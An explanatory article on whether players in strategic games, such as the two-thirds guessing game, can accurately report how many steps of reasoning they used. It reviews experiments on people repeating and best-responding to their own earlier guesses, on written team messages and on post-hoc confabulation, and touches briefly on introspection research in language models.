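# How well people and AI systems can report the depth of their own strategic reasoning

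## Steps of reasoning about other people, and what it means to report them

Strategic reasoning is the reasoning people do when their best choice depends on what others choose. A bidder in an auction tries to guess the other bids, while the other bidders do the same. In principle this guessing could go on forever, because each bidder can consider what the others will do, what they expect him to do, and what they think he expects of them. In practice people usually stop after a step or two, and economists have run many experiments since the 1990s to estimate how many steps they take. Those experiments mostly don't show whether people know how many steps they took. The same question now applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can make strategic choices and also produce fluent explanations of them.

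### The two-thirds game

One guessing game makes the steps unusually visible. Everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, simultaneously and without talking, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The game descends from John Maynard Keynes's 1936 comparison of professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. In Keynes's contest, someone who reasons one step and someone who reasons four may well pick the same face. The two-thirds multiplier avoids this problem because each further step leads to a lower number.

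Suppose a player assumes that the others pick at random. Their average will be about 50, and two-thirds of 50 is 33.3. But if the others reason the same way, the average will be 33.3, and the best number to name is 22.2. The next step gives 14.8, the one after that 9.9, and so on down towards 0. Everyone naming 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only set of choices from which no player could gain by changing alone. If everyone named 10, for example, each player would do better by going lower.

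Real players stop far short of that. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, the economist Rosemarie Nagel (1995) reported running the game with 67 people in four sessions. The average first-round number was 36.73, so the winning number was about 25. Nobody chose 0, and anyone who had would have lost to a player who stopped after two steps. Reasoning more than about one step further than the other players is a mistake in this game.

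Nagel then checked whether choices clustered around the numbers that the steps predict. Almost half fell within the bands she drew around the first step (30 to 37) and the second (20 to 25). A player picking whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random would land in those bands about 14 percent of the time. Only 6 to 10 percent of choices were at the third step or beyond. This is good evidence that many players did something like reasoning in steps down from 50, but much weaker evidence about any particular player, since some of those in a band will have chosen their number in another way.

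The number of steps also depends on the starting point. A game theorist might start at 100 and argue that no choice above 66.7 is sensible, then none above 44.4, then none above 29.6. If the target is half the average, starting at 50 and starting at 100 lead to the same numbers, and 25 is one step from 50 but two steps from 100. Nagel used two-thirds partly because the two starting points then lead to different numbers, and her data fit a start at 50 better. The starting point also changes with experience. Her groups played four rounds, and by the last one the median choice in the two-thirds sessions had fallen to between 3 and 10. A choice of 7 is about five steps from 50, but the most common depth was still two when counted from the previous round's average, which the players had just seen on the blackboard.

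### Two models of where reasoning stops

Economists call the general version of this step-counting level-k. A level-0 player does not reason about others. The level-0 belief is what the other players assume such a person will do, and in the guessing game it is usually a random pick averaging 50. A best response is the choice that pays most, given what one expects the others to do. Writing $a_k$ for the choice of a level-$k$ player and $BR$ for the best response, the whole model is

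$$a_k = BR(a_{k-1}), \quad k \geq 1,$$

which in the two-thirds game comes to $a_k = 50 \cdot (2/3)^k$. (This ignores the fact that a player's own number counts towards the average. In a group of 15 whose other members average 50, the number that lands exactly on the target is 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that anyone bothered with this correction.)

A level-2 player in this model believes that every single opponent is at level 1, which is a strange thing to be sure of. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced it with a belief that the others are a mixture. Let $f(h)$ be the true share of players who do $h$ steps. A player who does $k$ steps believes that the share is

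$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k,$$

and zero for everyone at $k$ or above. Such a player gets the relative numbers of shallower reasoners right and misses everyone else. For $f$ they use a Poisson distribution, a standard curve for counts that has a single parameter, here the average number of steps.

The change affects how many steps a choice implies. Suppose players take an average of 1.5 steps, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for general use. A two-step player then expects 40% of the others to pick at random and 60% to name 33.3. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and names 26.7, compared with 22.2 in level-k. A three-step player names 23.9, a four-step player names 22.8, and the choice never drops below about 22.3 however many steps are added. So a player who names 22 has done two steps according to the first model and any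 large number of steps according to the second.

Estimates of the average depth vary as well. Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, Camerer and colleagues' estimates average 1.6 steps and range from 0 to 4.9. The figure is 1.1 for Nagel's students, 1.0 for a group of chief executives and 3.7 for game theorists. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, fitted the same model to ten pooled data sets of two-player games and put the average between 0.51 and 0.59, about a third of the recommended value. Differences in the games and fitting methods probably explain much of the gap. Still, researchers infer the number of steps through a model, so the estimate depends on both the model and the data. Collins, in *Level-k thinking*, an online course chapter, also cautions that choices can match the theory without showing that players think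 this way.

In both models, every player assumes that their opponents reason fewer steps than they do. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level-1. A three-step player in the cognitive hierarchy model assumes that the others are a mixture of people who do two steps or fewer. Most players are wrong about this, because some of their opponents reason as many steps as they do or more.

Neither model includes an assumption about whether players know their own level. A level-2 player has a belief about the others and responds to it, but doesn't also need to think "I have taken two steps". Camerer and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they defend their assumption that people overlook deeper reasoners. They write that the brain has limits and "does not always understand its own limits". They offer this to make the assumption plausible, but their data do not test it. They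 also considered a version of the model with what they call self-awareness, and set it aside because it was harder to solve and fitted worse on the five data sets they tried. The term is misleading here, because it means that players allow for others who reason exactly as far as they do, which is again a belief about other people.

### Three kinds of depth

The models also leave open why a player's reasoning stops. Wright and Leyton-Brown define a player's level as the number of rounds of reasoning the player can perform. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, point out that the level could equally well be a belief about how far others reason. A player who thinks that everyone else stops at one step has no reason to go past two, however clever she is. The usual models produce the same choice in either case, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two.

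It helps to imagine one player who names 22, and to vary her reason.

A player might name 22 for different reasons. She may have started at 50, reasoned to 33 and then to 22, and been unable to go further even if asked. In that case, it did not occur to her that the others might also have reached 22. She may instead have seen at once that the chain runs to 0, but named 22 because she thinks most people in the room will stop at 33. Or she may not have thought about the others at all, and chosen 22 because two-thirds of something sounded low and her birthday is on the 22nd.

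Her played depth, the number of steps her choice implies, is two in every version, assuming the level-k model and a starting point of 50. Her stated depth is the number of steps she describes in her own account of her reasoning. In the first version she would describe two steps. In the second she might describe two, or she might describe the whole chain and then explain why she chose the number at step two. In the third, if she is candid, she would describe none. Her reasoning capacity is the largest number of steps she could carry out if she had reason to. It is two in the first version, has no obvious limit in the second, and can't be inferred from her choice in the third. Capacity can be much greater than played depth, and to measure it researchers have to change what the player believes about her opponents or what she stands to win.

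People often confuse these. "She only reasons two steps ahead" could refer to what she did, what she described or what she can do. A choice of 22 supports only the first reading, and only under certain assumptions.

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A self-report is anything an agent says about its own reasoning. The most direct kind is an account of the steps, such as "I assumed the average would be 50, then I assumed everyone would see that." Nagel collected accounts like this on sheets where players could explain their choices after each round, and she notes that the comments seem to support her model. A player can also state an expectation, such as "I think the average will be 33", which implies a best response of 22 without mentioning steps. A player can describe a rule, such as "I always go one lower than the obvious answer", which predicts choices in games the player has not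 played yet. Finally, a player can give a confidence rating, such as being 80% sure that nobody has a better number. This gives the least detail about the reasoning, although ideally a player who had overlooked a step would report lower confidence.

Any of these can match what the agent does. This match is called report accuracy, and a researcher can check it by comparing the report with the agent's choices. Grounding is a stronger property that requires the same internal state to produce both the behaviour and the self-report, so that the report is more than a plausible guess.

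A self-report can be accurate without being grounded in the state it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a language model that accurately describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The model produces this description because its training included such sentences, without inspecting its own architecture. By Lindsey's test, a description is grounded if it would have changed if the internal state had been different. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, make the same distinction and use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded. (They call accuracy "faithfulness", a word many researchers use more narrowly for whether the text a language model writes before its answer mentions what influenced the answer.) *Does It Make Sense to Speak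 of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophically minded paper, similarly requires a causal connection between the internal state and the report's description of it.

Suppose that a week later an experimenter asks the player with the birthday how she arrived at 22. She has forgotten about the birthday but now knows the game, so she works backwards from the number. Since 22 is two-thirds of 33, which is two-thirds of 50, she concludes that she must have taken two steps. Her report matches her played depth, but anyone who saw the number could have given it. To rule out the equivalent in language models, Lindsey separately requires that the report not depend on the model reading its own earlier output. Conversely, a player who does take two steps but slips in the arithmetic and writes down 32 may give an honest and well-grounded account that does not fit her choice.

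A report can therefore be accurate without being grounded, though accuracy is enough for many purposes. Someone who only wants to predict how a player will act in the same game next week can use an accurate report whatever its source. But in a new situation, the player's reasoning may depart from the usual pattern, and a report she has reconstructed from her past choices, or from general knowledge of how people behave, may then no longer be accurate.

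### Why depth is hard to check

Most tests of self-knowledge give researchers something to check a report against. If a person claims to know the capital of Australia, we can ask them to name it. In Lindsey's experiments, the researcher inserts a pattern of activity for a known concept into a language model's internal processing and asks whether the model detects anything unusual, so the researcher knows the right answer in advance. The best models in that study detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues train models on decision rules that the researchers invented.

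No such record exists for steps of reasoning, because no one can directly observe how many steps a player took. A researcher can infer the number from the player's choice, but only after assuming a starting point and a model of what the player thinks of the others. The example of 22 shows how much the result depends on both assumptions. The player's account gives a number more directly, but the account is what is being tested. Agreement between the two is encouraging, but the player who works backwards from her number would also produce perfect agreement.

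Asking players about their reasoning can also change it. Camerer and colleagues mention that when experimenters ask players what they expect the others to do, the estimated number of steps sometimes goes up, apparently because the question makes people think harder. A player's report might then be right about the reasoning that followed the question but wrong about what the player would have done if no one had asked.

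Because researchers cannot observe the steps of a player's reasoning, they check for consistency instead. They can compare what players expect with what they choose, or return to a player's earlier guesses and see whether she can match them, which many players cannot. Failures in these tests are more informative than successes, because an account that fits a player's choices may come from memory or from a good guess about her own reasoning. An account that contradicts her choices shows that she misdescribed something or changed her mind in between.

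## Players asked to repeat or answer their own earlier guesses

Researchers can test whether people know how they made their strategic choices by having them play a series of games, then bringing the same games back later and paying them for reproducing their earlier choices. Players who followed a rule should do better than those who chose on a whim, because they can apply the rule again and arrive at the same numbers. Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016), in *Who is Strategic?*, ran this test on 170 Stanford undergraduates. They mainly wanted to estimate how many people follow any definite rule, including rules that economists have not yet described. But the test also bears on self-knowledge, since a player mostly has to recover her own earlier choices to pass it.

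The players knew the session had two parts but learned what the second involved only after finishing the first. So they had made their choices before anything prompted them to examine their reasoning.

### Twenty games for two players

Fragiadakis and colleagues gave each player 20 different two-player guessing games to tell whether the player was following a rule or had matched one by chance. In each game, both players have a range of allowed guesses and a target, and both can see all of these numbers. Player $i$ tries to get her guess $x_i$ as close as possible to $t_i x_j$, her own target times the other player's guess. If that number falls outside her range, her best guess is the nearest allowed number.

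In game 1, player 1 can name any number from 100 to 900 and has a target of 0.5, which means player 1 wants to name half of player 2's number. Player 2 can name any number from 100 to 500 and has a target of 1.5, so player 2 wants to name one and a half times player 1's number.

If level 0 is a random pick from the other player's range, which runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$, a level-1 player aims for

$$x_i = t_i \cdot \frac{l_j + u_j}{2}.$$

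For player 1 this is half of 300, or 150. At level 2, player 1 expects the opponent to multiply the middle of player 1's range, 500, by 1.5. That gives 750, but the opponent's range ends at 500, so the opponent guesses 500. Player 1 then guesses half of that, or 250. The table continues the calculation and includes the number player 2 should name in reply to each guess.

| Player 1's rule | What she expects player 2 to name | Her guess | Best response from player 2's seat |
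|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 300 on average | 150 | 225 |
| Level 2 | 500 | 250 | 375 |
| Level 3 | 225 | 112.5 | 168.75 |
| Nash equilibrium | 150 | 100 | 150 |

In equilibrium player 1 would like to name 75, half of 150, but cannot go below 100.

Unlike in the two-thirds game, the guesses do not fall steadily with each further step of reasoning. The ranges and targets also change from game to game, so a player who follows one rule for 20 games leaves a pattern that another rule is unlikely to produce. In a single game, however, two different rules can give the same guess. In 19 of her 20 games, one participant guessed as close as she could to her own target times the middle of her own range. That rule uses no information about the opponent, yet for player 1 in game 1 it gives 250, which is also the level-2 guess.

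The players met a new anonymous opponent in each game and got no feedback. They had pocket calculators, and for the first few games the software made them wait a minute or two before they could submit a guess. A perfect guess always earned $2, and a guess that missed by 100 had about a 63% chance of earning $2.

### Repeating a guess and answering it

The researchers then split the players into groups. In the Replicate treatment, 63 players (not counting one whose computer failed) saw the same 20 games in the same order and earned more the closer they came to their own earlier guesses, which they could not see. For example, a player who had guessed 150 in game 1 would earn the most by guessing 150 again. On average, 45 minutes had passed since players last saw each game, and they had made 19 other guesses in between.

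In the BestRespond treatment, each of 76 other players took her former opponent's role, while a computer took her old role and repeated her guesses from the first part. The players knew this but, again, did not see the guesses. For example, a player who had guessed 150 in game 1 was now player 2, with a target of 1.5, so her best guess was 225. To find it, she had to realise that her opponent's number was her old guess, recover that guess, and multiply it by 1.5.

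Fragiadakis and colleagues included this treatment because a player can repeat a guess without having thought about her opponent. Someone might name 150 in game 1 because she always multiplies the middle of the other player's range by her own target. Her choices would look like level-1 reasoning even if she never imagined anyone picking at random. She could easily repeat her guesses and still not see why it helps to know that the computer will play them. A player who did form a belief about her opponent should see this at once. The researchers acknowledge that the treatment doesn't separate the two kinds of player perfectly, because responding to a known opponent takes only minimal strategic thought and some rule-of-thumb players might manage it.

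The researchers counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a unit of the right answer, and a player passed with at least 8 of 20 correct. They also used the first part of the session to check whether each player fitted a known type, which again required at least 8 of 20 guesses to fall within half a unit of the type's prediction. The types were levels 1 to 3, Nash equilibrium, and two "dominance" types, who rule out guesses that a sensible opponent would never make and then assume the opponent picks at random from the rest. Of the 150 players they could check this way, 45 fitted a type: 15 equilibrium, 14 level-1, 10 level-2, 2 level-3 and 4 the simpler dominance type.

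| Players | Repeated at least 8 guesses | Best-responded to at least 8 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31 of 63 (49%) | 31 of 76 (41%) |
| Fitted a known type | 13 of 18 (72%) | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Fitted no known type | 18 of 45 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

About half of the players reproduced fewer than 8 of the 20 guesses they had made less than an hour before. But most of those who had followed a recognisable strategic rule reproduced at least 8, and they found it no harder to best-respond to their old guesses than to repeat them. They missed by an average of 49 units when repeating and 54 when best-responding, against 74 and 98 for everyone else. People who reason strategically in a clear way usually seem to have enough access to that reasoning to use it again, even when playing as their own opponent.

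Many equilibrium guesses are easy to find again because they sit at one end of the range, but the equilibrium players do not account for this result in the BestRespond treatment, where 13 of the 17 level-k and dominance players also passed. The evidence is weaker in the Replicate treatment, where 8 of the 12 level-k and dominance players passed, compared with 18 of the 45 players who fitted no type. With groups this small, that difference could be chance. Level-1 players may also know their rule less well than deeper reasoners do. Five of nine could best-respond to their own guesses, compared with all six level-2 and level-3 players, but these groups are too small to be sure.

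A level-1 player who succeeds has done a level-2 calculation, which her earlier choices did not show she could do, now that she has a definite opponent to respond to. In game 1, her correct answer of 225 is exactly what a level-2 player would guess in the role of player 2.

In the Replicate treatment, players who fitted a known type reproduced 73% of their guesses that matched one of the types but only 23% of their other guesses. Players who fitted no type reproduced 29% of their non-matching guesses. Players who fitted a type were therefore no better than the others at reproducing guesses that matched no type, which suggests that they had remembered their rule rather than their individual guesses.

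### Checking for bad arithmetic and good memory

A player could fail the BestRespond treatment because she did not understand the task or could not do the multiplication. To check this, Fragiadakis and colleagues had ten players go through the same procedure with their old guesses visible on the screen. These players missed the best response 2 times out of 200. Another 20 players, who responded to random numbers displayed by a computer, missed it 3 times out of 400. Players who failed in the main treatment must therefore have had trouble recovering their own guesses or seeing that they needed them.

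In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) also had people play against their past selves, but in an auction. Each of two bidders privately sees a whole number from 0 to 10, and the object for sale is worth the higher of the two numbers to both of them. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. People tend to bid more than their own number. After participants had bid once for each possible number, they played against a computer that used their own earlier bids.

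A player who has been overbidding should now stop. Suppose she sees a 4 and bids 6, while the computer has a 3 and bids 5, as she once did with a 3. She wins and pays 5 for an object worth 4. If she bids 4 instead, she cannot pay more than the object is worth. Yet Ivanov and colleagues found little sign that people changed their bids, even in a group of 46 who could see all their earlier bids while they played.

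The people who could see their earlier bids did not respond well to them, so a lack of self-knowledge can't fully explain the poor responses of those whose bids were hidden. Fragiadakis and colleagues think the bidders could not work out a best response in this auction, or did not want to. The researchers' own guessing games avoid this problem because the best response is a single multiplication.

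The opposite worry is that players passed because they remembered the numbers. The 20 players who had responded to random numbers are a useful comparison here too, because they could not work out those numbers again and had to rely mainly on memory when the researchers asked them to repeat their guesses. They got between 1 and 7 right, averaging 3.9. A player with no memory of the numbers could have averaged 2.8 by assuming that the computer had named the middle of its range. None of them reached the bar of 8, while players in the Replicate treatment averaged 8.5.

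This makes it unlikely that many people passed by memorising numbers, but it may not rule out every kind of memory. A player might recall that she guessed slightly above her lower limit in one game because the opponent's target looked small. She couldn't apply that as a rule to all 20 games, but it is easier to remember than a randomly drawn number. Players who fitted no known type repeated about 7 guesses on average, well above 3.9, and such memories could account for some of the difference.

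### People who know an unusual rule

Twenty-eight players passed the second part without fitting any known type, 18 by repeating their guesses and 10 by best-responding to them. Fragiadakis and colleagues went through these players' choices individually and worked out what some of them had done. One was the player who multiplied her own target by the middle of her own range, and she could repeat her guesses. Another averaged the level-1 guesses for herself and her opponent.

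Two others guessed as close as they could to the number that a level-1 opponent would aim for, one of them in 17 games. For player 1 in game 1, this means naming 750. They seem to have done half of a level-2 calculation, working out what the opponent wants to name but not multiplying it by their own target. This makes little sense as a way of playing the game. Both players still best-responded to these guesses in the second part, so they could recover their own rule and work out the right response to it, even though the rule was a poor one.

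Seventeen of the 28 resembled neither a known type nor any other player, which made their rules hard to identify. An economist who looked only at the first part would have found no usable level for these people and might have attributed their choices to noise.

Among players who fitted no type, 40% of those in the Replicate treatment passed, compared with 20% of those in BestRespond. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the undiscovered rules are rules of thumb, which people can apply again without having any belief about an opponent. That is plausible, but different people took part in the two treatments, so the experiment doesn't identify any individual who could repeat her guesses but not answer them.

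### What a player needs to know in order to pass

Some of the difference between the groups follows from how the researchers formed them. A player fits a known type only if she has already matched one rule almost exactly in at least 8 of 20 games, so it would be surprising if she lost all consistency within the hour. The BestRespond result is harder to explain this way, because a player who keeps playing as she did before will usually get the wrong answer.

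Repeating a guess also requires very little self-knowledge. A player could forget her earlier guess, play game 1 again as if it were new, and arrive at 150 because she still thinks about such games in the same way. In the BestRespond treatment she also has to treat her own choice as her opponent's, but she can still find out what that choice was by replaying the game in her head. A prediction made this way is grounded, since the process that produced the guess also produces the prediction, but she doesn't have to know how that process works or how many steps it has.

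She might also predict her guess from a general idea of how people play. Researchers could test for this by checking whether players do equally well when answering a stranger's guesses, but none of the treatments includes that comparison. General knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the passes. The most common type, equilibrium, covered only 10% of players, so someone relying on how people usually play would rarely have come within half a unit of her own guess.

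### When a self-aware player fails

A player who varies her guesses within the lower third of her range could describe accurately how she had played and still fail the test, missing nearly every guess by more than half a unit. Fragiadakis and colleagues say that their method may not detect players who randomise on purpose. They suggest giving people a randomising device in a simpler game and asking them to mix their choices as they did before.

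Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, studied a game that makes this kind of failure easy to see. A player looks at a disk with five equal sectors, two black and three white, and earns money if she and her partner pick the same sector. The disk appears at a random rotation and may be flipped over, so players can't coordinate by choosing "the top one". A player who notices only the colours does best by picking black, which gives her a one in two chance of a match. But one white sector differs from the other two in its position. In one version of the disk, it is the one between the two black sectors. Two players who both notice this sector can match every time by picking it.

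In some sessions the partner was the player herself, and some people still failed to match their own choice. Such a player may know very well that she always picks black. Her knowledge is accurate but too coarse to identify one of the two black sectors. (People also chose differently with a partner than with themselves, which suggests that some of them saw the special sector but doubted that others would.)

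Many of the players who failed the guessing test may have had the same kind of coarse knowledge. A player who remembered only that she had avoided senseless guesses, and otherwise picked at random, would have missed her old numbers by about 136 units on average. Players in the Replicate treatment who fitted no type missed by 74, so they had some idea of what they had guessed. In the BestRespond treatment the equivalent players missed by 98, compared with 114 for someone with no further information about her own guesses, so whatever they remembered helped them little when they had to respond to those guesses.

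A player might also fail because she had changed how she thought about the games. There is little sign of this in the first part, where players made about as many senseless guesses in the last ten games as in the first ten. But the second part may have prompted new thoughts, and a player who now saw a better way to play would have had to set it aside to recover her old guess.

Fragiadakis and colleagues took the bar of 8 out of 20 from an earlier experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford and say they have no theoretical reason for it. Their main finding doesn't depend on it, since the players who fitted a type also had more correct answers and smaller misses on average. But a player can pass while getting 12 of the 20 games wrong. Even the players who fitted a known type reproduced only 58% of their guesses, which is most of them but short of complete self-knowledge.

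The test also covers only the same 20 games on the same afternoon. A player who can apply her rule again in these games may reason to a different depth in another kind of game. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested whether people keep the same level across different kinds of games and, according to Fragiadakis and colleagues, did not find strong consistency.

The experiment scores players only on the numbers they give. Two players might both name 150 in game 1, repeat it 45 minutes later and answer it with 225, yet one might say that she assumed her opponent would pick at random, and the other that she took the middle of a range and halved it. They would get the same scores whether or not either description was true.

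## Accounts given while deciding and accounts given afterwards

To learn how a player chose her number, a researcher has to ask her, and her answer may depend on when she is asked. Psychologists call a report concurrent if a person gives it while working on the problem, and retrospective if she gives it afterwards. For example, a player gives a concurrent report if she mutters "fifty, so thirty-three, so twenty-two" as she chooses, and a retrospective one if she explains her 22 at the end of the session. By then she may have forgotten some of her reasoning, and she knows which number she has to explain.

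### A message to a teammate

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, designed an experiment that collects players' explanations before they commit to a choice. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method*, repeated it with 72 students at the University of Virginia. Players form anonymous teams of two, which compete in the two-thirds game and split any winnings equally. Each player sends her teammate a suggested number and a single written message arguing for it. After reading what the other sent, each enters a final number, and a computer randomly picks one of the two as the team's choice.

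Players have a reason to explain themselves because their teammate's number has an even chance of counting. If a player thinks 22 will win and her teammate is about to enter 60, her message is the only way to change his mind. In the replication, winning earned each team member $12.50. Each player writes her message before seeing anything from her teammate, so the argument in it is her own.

### Why coders set two bounds

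Two research assistants who knew the level-k model classified the messages. They first read each message without the suggested number and recorded a lower bound, the fewest steps of reasoning that the message clearly showed. They also recorded the player's level-0 belief if the message gave one. They then saw the suggested number and recorded an upper bound, the most steps that the message and number could reflect. The assistants worked separately, then met to settle disagreements, and left an entry blank if the message was too vague or they couldn't agree.

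Suppose a player suggests 22 and writes, "People will go for something in the low 30s, so we should be below them." She may have a hunch that people like numbers in the 30s, in which case she has taken one step. Or she may have worked out that others will start at 50 and name 33, in which case she has taken two. The coders therefore give her a lower bound of one and an upper bound of two. They need both because a lower bound alone would treat everything she left out as something she didn't think, while an upper bound alone would credit her with reasoning she may never have done. They see the number late because someone who knows she suggested 22 could easily read two steps into a vague message.

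| Steps | Players with this lower bound | Players with this upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 15 |
| 1 | 31 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Left blank | 12 | 8 |

The coders gave both bounds to 56 players, and the two bounds were the same for only 28 of them. The most common result was a lower bound of one and an upper bound of two, as in the example. Even when players had a financial incentive to explain their reasoning clearly, half of the messages that the coders could classify did not show exactly how many steps the writer had taken.

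The average lower bound is about 1.05 steps and the average upper bound is 1.6. Camerer and colleagues estimated 1.1 steps from Nagel's very similar choice data, so messages and choices imply roughly the same depth on average. The lower bound is the better evidence for this because the coders set it without seeing the chosen numbers.

No message clearly showed three steps of reasoning. But three players mentioned that the reasoning leads to 0, and nobody suggested 0 in the two-thirds game. Those three could evidently follow the reasoning further than they wanted their team to take it, which a researcher could not have learned from the numbers they suggested.

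### Beliefs about people who don't reason strategically

Thirty-five of the 72 players stated a level-0 belief, with a mean of 57.6. In the original experiment, 36 players stated one, with a mean of 55.3. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets. Both means are significantly above the usual assumption of 50, perhaps because seeing the fraction two-thirds makes people think of higher numbers.

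Thirteen of the 35 players started from a belief of exactly 50, but the others' starting beliefs ranged from 0 to 100, so the standard model can miscount their steps. A player who expects careless people to average 75 and therefore names 50 has taken one step, but the model would count none. Her message can correct this mistake.

The researchers then compared these beliefs with the behaviour of players who showed no strategic reasoning. Eleven players had both bounds at zero, and their suggestions averaged 49.8. The difference between this and the stated mean of 57.6 was not statistically significant, and the original experiment also found no significant difference. With only 11 suggestions, ranging from 1 to 100, the comparison could easily miss a gap of 10 points or more. (In the 11–20 game, which the same students also played, stated beliefs and level-0 choices did differ significantly.)

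Wang and colleagues conclude that the method "reliably recovers the reasoning underlying observed choices" in the two-thirds game. That seems too strong, because one group of people stated the beliefs and a different group made the choices that matched them. A café customer may be right that most others order coffee, but this doesn't explain why she ordered tea. The match suggests that strategic players have a fairly good idea of how non-strategic players behave, and that coders can extract this idea from messages. It doesn't show that the reasoning in any player's message produced that player's number.

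A player might settle on 22 by instinct and then construct a two-step argument because she needs something to tell her teammate. The payment rewards messages that persuade, and an invented argument can be as persuasive as the real one. She might also leave out part of what she thought. If she saw that the chain runs to 0, she may decide that mentioning it would only confuse her teammate. (A language model's chain of thought, which it also writes before its answer, raises the same problem.)

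The task may also change how players reason. Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski point out in *Does communicating within a team influence individuals' reasoning and decisions?* that if being on a team affects how people think before any messages are exchanged, team experiments have limited validity as evidence about individual reasoning. The later games in the replication give some reason to worry about this. The same players then played for one-third and then half of the average, and the number with a lower bound of at least two rose from 16 to 24 and then to 30. The games aren't strictly comparable because the fractions differed, but the players had learned no results between games, and they had practised writing arguments and read their teammates' arguments. Reading a message certainly affected choices. In the two-thirds game, the average fell from 36.6 for suggested numbers to 31.4 for final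 numbers.

### Explanations after the fact

A player who explains her choice only after making it has even more opportunity to invent a reason. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people do this routinely. On their account, someone who is asked why she did something thinks of a plausible cause and reports that, rather than recalling the process that produced her behaviour, although to her it may feel like remembering.

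In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have denied it because the idea sounded silly.

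In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first detergent, or other kind of thing, that came to mind. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But for some words nobody reported an effect, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably affected.

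The students who said they named Tide because their mothers used it may have been right. If the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway. The others may have needed both the word pair and a familiar brand. The experiment shows that the students overlooked one influence, but it can't show that the reasons they gave played no part.

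Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that used outside observers to test whether people have any special knowledge of their own reasons. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades, was physically attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had affected each judgement. Other women, the observers, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgement without seeing the application.

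| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, at 0.98. Everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. For the other judgements, the readers' reports bore little relation to the actual effects but closely resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same common knowledge. They propose crediting people with awareness of their reasons only when their reports are more accurate than those of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

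This is a useful test of grounding. It is hard to pass in the two-thirds game because an observer who saw only the number 22 could infer the same two steps that the player reports.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about individuals than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares group averages for only five details, so one unusual detail could change it a lot, and some readers may have known their own reasons well. Nisbett and Wilson also say they picked the situations for their studies largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, although the two researchers' own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They accept that people might do better if researchers interrupted them mid-decision or coached them to observe their own thinking.

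### Reasons for choices people had not made

These studies mostly find mistakes by comparing groups. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to catch individuals explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials, the experimenter then handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. Three times, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

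Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including later reports of having noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. In half of the sets the faces looked little alike, but this made no significant difference. Even with dissimilar faces and unlimited time to choose, participants immediately noticed no more than 27% of the switches. The researchers call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

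Most participants then explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only the switched face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so these explanations cannot have described their original reasons. Others described the face they had actually chosen, for example by praising the woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different, solemn woman. Many explanations were too general to assign to either face.

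Explanations given after a switch were about as long as the others, and raters who didn't know which were which found them equally detailed, emotional and confident. The only clear difference was that participants questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but they did so in only 5% of those explanations. A listener could not have used confidence or detail to tell when someone was explaining a choice they had never made.

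Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants weren't just too polite to mention the switch. The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and participants noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even for cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

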